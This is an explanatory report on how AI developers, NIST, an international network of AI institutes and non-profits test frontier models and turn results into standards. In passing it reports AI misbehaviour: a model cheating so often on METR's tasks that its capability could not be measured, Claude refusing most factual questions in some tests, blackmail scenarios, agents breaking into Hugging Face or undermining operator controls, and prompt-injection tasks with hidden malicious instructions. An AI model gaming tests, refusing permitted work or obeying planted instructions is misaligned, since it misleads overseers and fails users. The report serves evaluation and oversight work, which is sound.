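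Publication also lets readers see which tests each company ran and how the grader went wrong, and compare six models on the same tests. The Forum's channel allows none of this. The two companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to ask for kinder wording. However, the finished reports describe GPT-4.1 explaining how to weaponise anthrax and Claude refusing most factual questions in some tests, and they show little sign that the companies agreed to go easy on each other.

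It's unclear how much of this testing required an agreement. Anthropic had already published blackmail results for OpenAI's models, which anyone could access through the API. By cooperating, the companies mainly gained relaxed filters and a chance to correct mistakes. OpenAI found that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched its own existing research priorities. Both companies reported that their next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did better on misuse and sycophancy, but neither attributed a particular improvement to the other's tests.

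The exercise did not lead directly to a standard. OpenAI concluded that more standardised test tools would make future rounds easier, and thought government institutes and other independent evaluators could help most with this. Anthropic expected coordinated testing to remain a small part of its work because it takes so much organising. It preferred to release test materials publicly, as it was already doing with SHADE-Arena, the blackmail scenarios and an auditing agent. Neither report names a test that either company took up from the other, and both came out too early to show whether outsiders would adopt the materials. Anthropic later worked on an auditing tool called Petri, trying to make its simulated conversations look more like real use.

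### The contract of 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported that the companies had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to retain the other's data, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). The deal excluded unreleased models, according to *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

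Press accounts disagree about whether the talks were still going on. Rai and the law firm Fladgate, in its *AI Round-Up* (2026) at the end of October, both described them as continuing. But the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* that lawyers had been working on the agreement early in the year. The Information's source did not know whether the lawyers had finished before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but he relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting.

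The earlier date is more convincing because it comes with details from the source and fits the word "neared" in the original headline. Both companies declined to comment. No signed agreement had been reported by mid-November, so the outcome is unknown.

The terms would have made the arrangement more dependable than the 2025 one, which either company was free to end. They would not have helped anyone stop a dangerous model before release, and the press accounts mention no duty to publish results or fix problems. The promise not to retain data was presumably meant to prevent distillation and protect trade secrets. If it covered transcripts, though, a tester could not recheck a disputed score, as OpenAI did when it found its grader's mistakes.

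### Testing before release

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both developers, has proposed a more ambitious scheme. In July 2026 he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, with government stepping in only as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. At a conference in September he explained that developers would give competitors early API access to a model, and the competitors would run their own tests and warn the public about any serious problem the developer left unfixed, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026).

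Musk wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to test each other's models. He compared the present system to pupils marking their own homework. He said the other companies had not agreed, as La Tercera reported in *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

His scheme would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise by testing models while the results could still change a launch. If a company ignored a documented warning and its model then hurt people, the warning would also be evidence against it in court. Musk sees this as an incentive to fix problems, but Ehsan argues that it also gives companies a reason to refuse testing, because taking part creates a written record of known risks. He concludes that cross-testing can't remain voluntary for long. That seems right for tests before release, when the stakes are highest,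 though the 2025 exercise shows that companies will volunteer for tests of models already on sale.

Secrecy is another obstacle. A tester learns what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, and could also use the model's answers to train its own, which is known as distillation. Testing adds little distillation risk for commercial models, since any customer can collect their answers. The risk is greater when testers get access before release, particularly if they include foreign competitors whom American developers already suspect of copying.

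Competitors would also have mixed motives when reporting problems. A company might exaggerate a problem to delay a rival's launch by weeks. But if the same few companies test each other every few months, they may all become lenient, because each knows that a harsh report may bring one in return. Ehsan worries that two dominant companies could certify each other and raise the cost of entry for smaller ones without improving safety much. An outside body could reduce these problems by choosing some of the tests and checking disputed results. The planned joint standards authority described below might suit this role.

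By mid-November both companies had turned to evaluators that don't sell competing models. OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that can include access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic was to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, as Punto Informatico reported in *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A company would be unlikely to give a competitor that much access. But these evaluators lack the private tests a rival developer has built up while finding and fixing faults in its own frontier models.

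## The NIST AI Consortium: a government body gathers evidence and drafts standards

The NIST AI Consortium brings together frontier developers, their customers, their critics and independent testers. NIST, which hosts the consortium, also drafts standards, so in principle it could use lessons from a member's tests in a text for ISO. NIST announced the group in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it grew to more than 280 organisations. In May 2026, after a long quiet period, NIST dropped "safety" from the name and invited new members.

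### Joining the consortium

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, any organisation, including a foreign one, may apply if it can contribute expertise, data, products or models, but individuals can't join. Each applicant sends a letter of interest describing its proposed role and contribution. NIST vets the applicants and selects from those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. In the first round, which ended in January 2024, NIST received over 600 letters, and by 8 February the consortium had more than 200 members. NIST later stopped accepting letters, but since May 2026 it has accepted them without a deadline, and it expects to review them about twice a year.

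A new member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal agency and an outside partner. The CRADA must name everyone who will work on the consortium's projects, even informally or briefly. A company that wants to bring in a jailbreak specialist for a week must first wait for NIST to return a signed amendment.

NIST expects members to offer technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure, or meeting space. A university without its own model can still contribute a measurement specialist. NIST does not promise to use what members offer.

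The amended CRADA also limits public statements. Members may say they are working with NIST on a new measurement science, using set wording that includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium. They can repost NIST's announcements, but must send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for clearance. These rules stop a company from advertising its membership as a safety certificate. They also make it hard for a member to complain publicly if it thinks NIST has ignored a serious finding.

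The membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190 names, down from 280. NIST gives no reason for the drop. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, so some may have declined or not finished the paperwork. The list includes the Frontier Model Forum, all six of its members, and xAI, which is not a member of the Forum. It also includes the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the tractor maker Deere, the New York Public Library and the National Fair Housing Alliance. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

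### What happens to members' data

NIST's rules for handling information depend on how it receives that information. It does not treat anything in a letter of interest as proprietary, and it makes comments on its draft standards, including attachments, part of the public record.

One of the consortium's task groups supports NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST has a separate agreement for companies that submit an AI application to ARIA for testing. Contractors arrange for people to use the application and collect the logs and results. They remove details that identify individual users and assessors before passing the material to NIST. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* allows NIST to publish the results and the anonymised non-proprietary data.

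The CRADA covers intellectual property for other work inside the consortium. NIST offers the CRADA template to qualifying applicants, but doesn't explain in its public FAQs whether a member's competitors can see the data it contributes. A frontier developer would want to know this before sharing an unpublished jailbreak.

NIST may also set up separate groups for research on national security. It would choose the participants at its sole discretion and impose extra security rules, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. A company could therefore belong to the consortium but have no access to its most sensitive work.

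### The six task groups

When it renamed the consortium, NIST divided the work among six groups.

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | A draft standard for judging whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in ARIA |
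| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked account of the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | With the intelligence research agency IARPA, remedies for misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in language models |
| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
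| Chemical and Biological Security | Sharing insights on how to measure AI capabilities relevant to these fields |

The groups on TEVV and documentation have the clearest route to a standard, because the first could produce a common testing framework and the second a reporting format. No group has the task of setting an acceptance threshold. The chemical and biological group probably deals with the most dangerous findings, but NIST's description mentions sharing approaches to measurement, not results.

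Outsiders will have trouble following the groups' progress, because NIST makes the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes available to members. The list of groups has grown since May, and by October it included Task Group 8, which works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents.

### The zero draft on testing

A zero draft is a detailed proposal for a standard that NIST writes before a standards body begins its own work. NIST started the zero drafts project in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them. It offered four topics for comment and chose two: testing, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV), and public documentation of AI models and datasets.

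Much of NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the TEVV draft distinguishes terms that people in the field often mix up. Suppose a bank orders a chatbot that must answer within two seconds and never reveal account details. Verification means checking the finished chatbot against these specifications, and validation means checking that it meets the bank's needs in actual use. The chatbot could pass verification but fail validation if the bank had specified the wrong things. Verification and validation are both types of evaluation, the broadest of the four terms. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which the tester measures a defined characteristic by a fixed, repeatable procedure, such as scoring the chatbot on 1,000 prepared questions.

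The planned standard would also cover how an organisation sets objectives, chooses methods and pays for the work. The outline warns that if a company evaluates the security of its model but overlooks the infrastructure around it, the result would not describe the security of the whole system. It calls for reports to explain what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and how they may change over time. For systems based on large language models, NIST thinks it is probably impossible to establish some characteristics with complete certainty.

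The standard would not prescribe particular tests because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. NIST plans to describe current methods in an appendix instead. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard while choosing different tests and pass marks.

Anyone can email comments as a letter, a marked-up copy or a list of points, so individuals can take part in this stage even though they can't join the consortium. Organisations can also hold listening sessions with NIST. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, also lists the consortium and an AI Standards Coordination Working Group as sources of input.

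The comments on the outline include letters from the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include many leading AI developers. Both letters are dated 12 September 2025, the deadline for comments that NIST would consider in writing the first full draft.

NIST reads the comments and writes a full draft, then asks for more comments and revises the draft, possibly several times. NIST says the result should reflect what contributors want but is ultimately NIST's own proposal. Unlike national bodies at ISO, contributors do not vote on the wording.

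NIST then plans to submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it before the usual drafting and voting could begin. NIST formatted the document in the ISO/IEC style to make this easier. After submitting the text, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body, and other countries may change the text considerably.

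The first stage has been slow. At the end of July 2026, nearly 17 months after the project began, NIST's project page still had only an outline for TEVV. NIST did release a draft on documentation that month and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

The documentation draft may affect test results sooner than the testing draft. NIST asked in its *Extended Outline* (2025) how to include descriptions of tests in its templates for models and datasets. If the final templates have fields for the test harness and the scoring method, a reader could tell why two developers report different scores for the same model.

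In August 2026, NIST also published the TEVV-Athlon framework, which is guidance separate from the zero draft. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

### Opinion and test data

There is no public evidence so far that test data shaped the TEVV draft. NIST chose topics it considered to have a scientific basis and asked contributors for academic papers and practical examples. But the outline presents no test results and does not trace its recommendations to any. Dunietz names the consortium as a source without saying what its members supplied. In the Chamber's letter, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) praised the process as science-based, but this is a lobby group's opinion of the procedure.

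Much of the outline, such as the distinction between verification and validation, has little need of experimental evidence. But NIST could test the more important claim that a shared framework will help organisations evaluate systems consistently. It could ask five laboratories to plan and carry out an evaluation of the same chatbot using the draft. If three found the chatbot fit for its purpose and two did not, NIST could look for the clause they had read differently and rewrite it. The standard would then be based partly on test data, even if it named no test methods.

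### CAISI's tests of frontier models

NIST obtains test data on frontier models through CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can measure what the model itself can do. The agreements also allow classified testing, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

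Microsoft and CAISI are developing shared datasets and procedures for finding unexpected behaviour in a model and ways to misuse it. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft promises to share what it learns, but gives no date and does not commit to publishing test results.

An earlier agreement gave developers more control over their findings. Scale AI, a company that tests models, agreed to develop new evaluations with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. A developer could have Scale run them and then choose whether to share the results with the government. The institute planned to use evaluation data to inform standards, but if developers shared mainly their good results, the people writing those standards would get too favourable a picture of the industry.

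CAISI publishes some of what it learns as guidance. An early example was the draft NIST AI 800-2 on automated tests, described above. By the autumn CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 24 November it requested comments on another draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift usually means the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system. If 20 per cent of beginners complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 35 per cent do so with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

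Edwards's account of the May announcement gives the number of evaluations, but no scores and no names of unreleased models. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on a model without its safeguards could help an attacker, and evaluators can't put classified results into a public draft. But readers of the guidance then have to trust that it follows from tests they can't see.

The best-documented example of what reaches the consortium is a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, issued in October 2026 by CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They apply when an AI agent acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. Under the practices, developers should, for example, confirm that they have contained the agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government. The practices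 draw on established methods for handling cyber incidents and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8 gave feedback on the practices.

In this case the consortium commented on advice drawn partly from CAISSI's tests, but the account does not mention members seeing any results. A company's engineers could tell NIST that a containment step would not work in practice, but without the test results they could not judge whether CAISSI had drawn the right lesson from them. Developers are planning a private standards authority, discussed below, that may overlap with some of this work.

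### The renaming and the place of safety

The consortium was originally meant to support safe and trustworthy AI, especially in the most capable models. Its founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), promised that the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that the May 2026 announcement was the first news of the consortium in some time.

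It is unclear whether all work paused. NIST said in its FAQs in July that activities would "resume in earnest in August 2026", but NIST (2026) had described the research as ongoing in its formal notice of the renaming. Perhaps a few projects continued while most stopped. Feedback from Task Group 8 shows that at least one group was working by October.

The government presents the renaming as an expansion. NIST said the consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. It cited a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had recommended using the consortium to develop a measurement science for AI. FedScoop described the change as part of a wider move away from safety under President Trump, whose administration had removed "Safety" from the AI Safety Institute's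 name in 2025.

NIST's wording supports FedScoop's reporting. In 2023 the agency gave four reasons for expanding its work on AI measurement: managing risks, protecting the public and the planet, reducing market uncertainty and encouraging innovation. In 2026 its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, used almost the same sentence but gave only the last reason, encouraging innovation. NIST also removed seven subjects, including AI safety, red teaming and fairness, from the list of expertise it wants from members, and added security vulnerabilities.

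The task groups have changed less than the wording. NIST restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which is safety work. The group supporting ARIA deals with risks and impacts. BENGAL covers misinformation and attacks on models, though its aim is to make language models useful to intelligence analysts. The remaining three groups work on test methods and documentation, which are useful both for safety and for judging whether a product works well. Only BENGAL has much to do with adoption, and no group is devoted to AI-enabled science, though NIST announced both as aims.

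Judging by the groups' descriptions, both the government and its critics therefore seem to overstate the change. The 2023 plan included guidance on red teaming and on authenticating digital content, but none of the six groups is dedicated to either. However, Task Group 8 works on containing AI agents, a safety problem that the 2023 plan did not list separately.

The name has since changed again. An executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and Executive Gov now calls the group the NIST SI Consortium. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST still uses the name AI Consortium on its application page, but it now asks members there for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology",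 which the 2023 notice called "AI Metrology".

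## The international network of AI institutes: making test results comparable

The United States also works on test methods with other governments through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and their national AI institutes do most of the work. The members set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They confirmed its new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name leaves out the word "Safety", which was later dropped from the NIST consortium's name too. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026.

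### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed all three in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found no later exercise by October 2026.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan, with the UK leading a cybersecurity strand | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for cybersecurity |
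| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Material | Three benchmarks, including one in 14 languages | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 hacking exercises |

The two exercises in 2025 were mainly meant to improve test methods, so the problems the institutes ran into are more useful than the scores.

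In the multilingual exercise, Singapore put up to 699 prompts per language to each of two models. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people fluent in the language did the same. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

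The automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages the rate was 5 per cent or less. Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator did not.

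Errors this large can easily change a result. If all the disagreements in Japanese raised the automated judge's score, a model that scored 80 per cent with that judge would score about 61 per cent with people.

The languages were also hard to compare. Canada tested Cantonese only on privacy and intellectual property, not on jailbreaks. Safeguards against jailbreaks were generally the weakest, and in the other non-English languages where the institutes tested them, jailbreak prompts also caused the most disagreement between the automated judge and people. A simple average would therefore make Cantonese look better than it should. Canada's annotators also judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts about illegal acts didn't make sense in that context.

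### Judging agents

The agent exercise gave models simulated tools, such as email or a bank account, and tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, or were vague enough for the agent to leak private data by accident. Two language models judged each agent's whole sequence of actions. After feedback from the multilingual exercise, the organisers this time kept the judges' verdicts off the human annotators' main sheet. The annotators in that earlier exercise may therefore have been influenced by the automated judge, in which case its true error rate was higher than the published one.

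People and automated judges disagreed far more about agents than about chat answers. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found disagreement rates of 15 to 36 per cent for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. The rates were usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were mostly too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than people. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges classified the request as benign.

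On average across the languages, one agent passed about 46 per cent of the tests and the other about 23 per cent. These figures don't measure danger alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed in execution. Translation also caused some failures. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool would stop working. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting pass rates separately for each kind of scenario, which would at least keep incompetent agents from being mistaken for dangerous ones.

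### Three institutes run the same hacking tests

For the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia used two benchmarks, Cybench with 40 exercises and Intercode with 79. In each exercise, an agent must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into or decoding something. The institutes first ran a common baseline of ten attempts per exercise to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then each varied different settings.

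Most of the settings mattered less than expected. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on success, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped. More randomness in the output lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. The stronger model, which the institutes called Model E, succeeded in 67.5 per cent of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench.

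The number of attempts also mattered. Model F, the weaker model, solved 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises on some attempts but not on others. A tester who ran each exercise only once could have got a noticeably different set of solved exercises the next day.

The institutes then read the transcripts and found that problems with the test had caused some of the failures. On one exercise, both models failed all ten attempts. In the attempt the institutes examined, the virtual machine could not reach a file on the internet that opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another exercise gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. That mistake alone could change a model's Intercode score by only half a percentage point, because each model made 790 attempts. Faults in the test environment were much more common. A keyword search found signs of them in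 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's.

Some of Model E's lead over Model F may therefore come from the environment. Model F may also have coped worse with the same faults, since it tended to give up where Model E kept trying. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Seah and colleagues suggest that evaluators consider excluding exercises that agents repeatedly fail because of such faults. If one institute excluded them and another did not, the two would publish different scores from identical runs.

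### Who runs the tests

Singapore and the UK led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them, according to Adan and colleagues. Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated judges proved unreliable in Kiswahili, and Kenya's staff, who were best placed to notice, had little control over the scoring tools.

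Canada's position suggests that money is not the whole explanation. It is also unclear from the records whether either country wanted a larger role, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand. This would cost more and take longer, but it would produce more independent repeat runs, which comparability depends on. In the multilingual exercise, only Japan and Australia repeated any of Singapore's tests, each in one language.

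### What the members agree on

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out eight points of consensus that the network published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, match the model's settings to that purpose, and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results even when resources are short, state the uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Finally, they should describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

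A developer would find it hard to object to any of this, and it sets no requirement that a model could fail. The open questions were more contentious, and members have since written about several of them.

| Question open in February 2026 | What members have since proposed |
|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems as well as models? | Singapore recommends realistic test environments, and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result |
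| What should they prioritise when resources are limited? | France recommends starting from the decision the test will inform, and running light tests before deeper ones |
| What should they share, and what should they keep back? | Canada recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada expects wider use of templates but wants them to stay flexible |
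| Should a test start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm? | Canada asks evaluators to name the risks they are testing for |

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its guide to automated tests at a meeting in Seoul in July. The guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), recommends that for a fair comparison, evaluators always score models' outputs with the same criteria and graders. They need not always produce the outputs in the same way, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

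Two models might score 60 and 40 per cent with the same prompt, but 60 and 58 when each gets the prompt that suits it best. The 20-point gap is relevant to a company that has to use that one prompt, but a government that wants to know what each model could do in the hands of a determined attacker needs the 2-point gap. A shared test setup can put some models at a disadvantage, as in Anthropic's 2025 tests of OpenAI's models, which had to write tool requests in a format designed for Claude.

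Tuning each model separately gives evaluators a lot of freedom, and two honest evaluators may stop tuning at different points. NAAIMES therefore asks them to record every setting they tried and to keep full logs of the tested model and any judge model. It also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, in case a provider is serving a degraded copy of the model. The check is sensible, but an evaluator who investigates only when the scores differ will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

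### What a report should disclose

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's ISED, proposes the minimum information that every evaluation report should include. Each report would give the method, the exact model and settings, and the limits of the results. It would also state the purpose of the test, the kind of use the test applies to, and any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer.

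The paper proposes that evaluators withhold three kinds of material. The first is questions about making weapons or attacking computer systems, which could help someone do it. The second is working jailbreaks, which attackers could copy. The third is test questions more generally, because once they are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and a high score then means little. ISED thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce this last risk substantially.

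Findings withheld from the public can still be shared with others. A developer may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it, and under the paper's proposal, governments and trusted testing bodies could see more than the public does. Members of the network could also keep test sets secret and run them on everybody's models. Outsiders would then have to trust their results, much as they have to trust the Frontier Model Forum's account of its own exchanges.

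The network's own reports fall short of Canada's minimum in how they identify the models tested. The report on the multilingual exercise names the two models but does not show which scores belong to which, and the report on the agent exercise does not name its models at all. Anonymity presumably made it easier for governments to publish together, and it does little harm to the lessons about method. But outsiders cannot repeat the agent tests on the same models, although the members say good reporting should make that possible.

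### One model, three results

In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had begun before the model's release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, by giving it over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

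METR detected cheating on these tasks more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) warned that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. R&D World gives the estimates under each treatment. Suppose a safety standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. It would have treated the estimates as follows.

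| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | Extra safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | No |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | About 71 hours | Yes |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Yes |

Even the middle estimate has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to support a firm decision. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

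A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. A model attempts ten long tasks of equal length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the four runs with cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so the same ten runs could put it below, above or exactly at the length of these tasks.

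If a standard let developers choose the scoring rule, a developer could pick the one that let its model pass. Setting METR's usual rule in advance, which counts cheating as failure, would remove that choice but create an odd incentive, because a model that cheated more would get a shorter time horizon and so face fewer safeguards. Counting cheating as success could overstate a model's ability, since the model might score high because the test was badly secured. NAAIMES recommends several ways to prevent and detect cheating, but its guide sets no rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats.

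A reporting rule could require the evaluator to define cheating, explain how it checked for it, and publish how often it occurred and the result under each way of scoring it. The people setting the threshold would still have to choose one way of scoring, but they would know how much that choice changed the result. Without such a rule, they might have seen only the 11.3-hour figure and thought the model was comfortably below the limit.

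METR's post also discloses, as Canada's minimum would require, that OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the test and that its communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its own harness. Such a guide can help an evaluator get the best performance from a model, but comparing companies also requires a test that none of them designed.

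### From guidance to a binding rule

The network's guide has no legal force. UK AISI's announcement mentions no formal standard or law that has adopted it. There has been little time for that, since ISO's default voting and comment periods alone are longer than the guide has existed. Australia's government posted the guide on its website on 24 July, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes it as help for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

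The closest link to a legal regime is a footnote in which NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity, meaning that the result is sound within the test and also holds outside it. An evaluator could use the guide to help meet those requirements, but that doesn't mean the code endorses the guide.

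Singapore may bring the lessons into a formal standard, because it ran most of the language and agent tests and also proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8. In its next guidance, the network will pay particular attention to AI agents, the area where its automated judges did worst.

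## Public benchmarks that grade models: AILuminate and the FAR.AI minimal standard

Two non-profit organisations have gone further than the International Network by publishing verdicts on named models. MLCommons has used its AILuminate benchmark to grade chatbots from Poor to Excellent since December 2024. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards in July 2026, along with test results for models from four leading developers. Both based their standards on what existing models achieve, but MLCommons used small open models as its reference, while FAR.AI used the best-defended commercial ones.

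### Who built AILuminate

MLCommons grew out of a group that compared the speed of AI systems, and its board includes universities as well as small and large companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an open working group, mainly researchers and engineers, with eight workstreams led by volunteers. The group settled design questions, such as which hazards to test, by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period among the benchmark's limitations.

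The working group chose 12 hazards.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass harm |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice (medical, legal, financial, electoral) |

Anyone using the benchmark can leave out a contextual hazard that doesn't matter for their product. The rules for judging answers are sometimes lenient. For example, a medical answer passes if it comes with a suitable disclaimer, because the raters do not check whether the advice is correct. A chatbot can therefore get a good grade for specialised advice by warning its users, even if the advice is bad.

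### Hidden prompts and automated judges

Three contractors wrote 24,000 prompts in English. MLCommons uses 12,000 for the official test, 1,000 per hazard, and keeps them secret. The other 12,000 are practice prompts for developers. A tenth of these are public, and developers can request the full practice set. The prompts imitate users who ask directly for something harmful and users who know a few simple tricks, but not expert attackers.

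Several language models then judge the answers, so that the result doesn't depend on any single developer's model. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three people had each labelled. It does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise build the same judge into its product as a filter and get a perfect score even if the product weren't perfectly safe.

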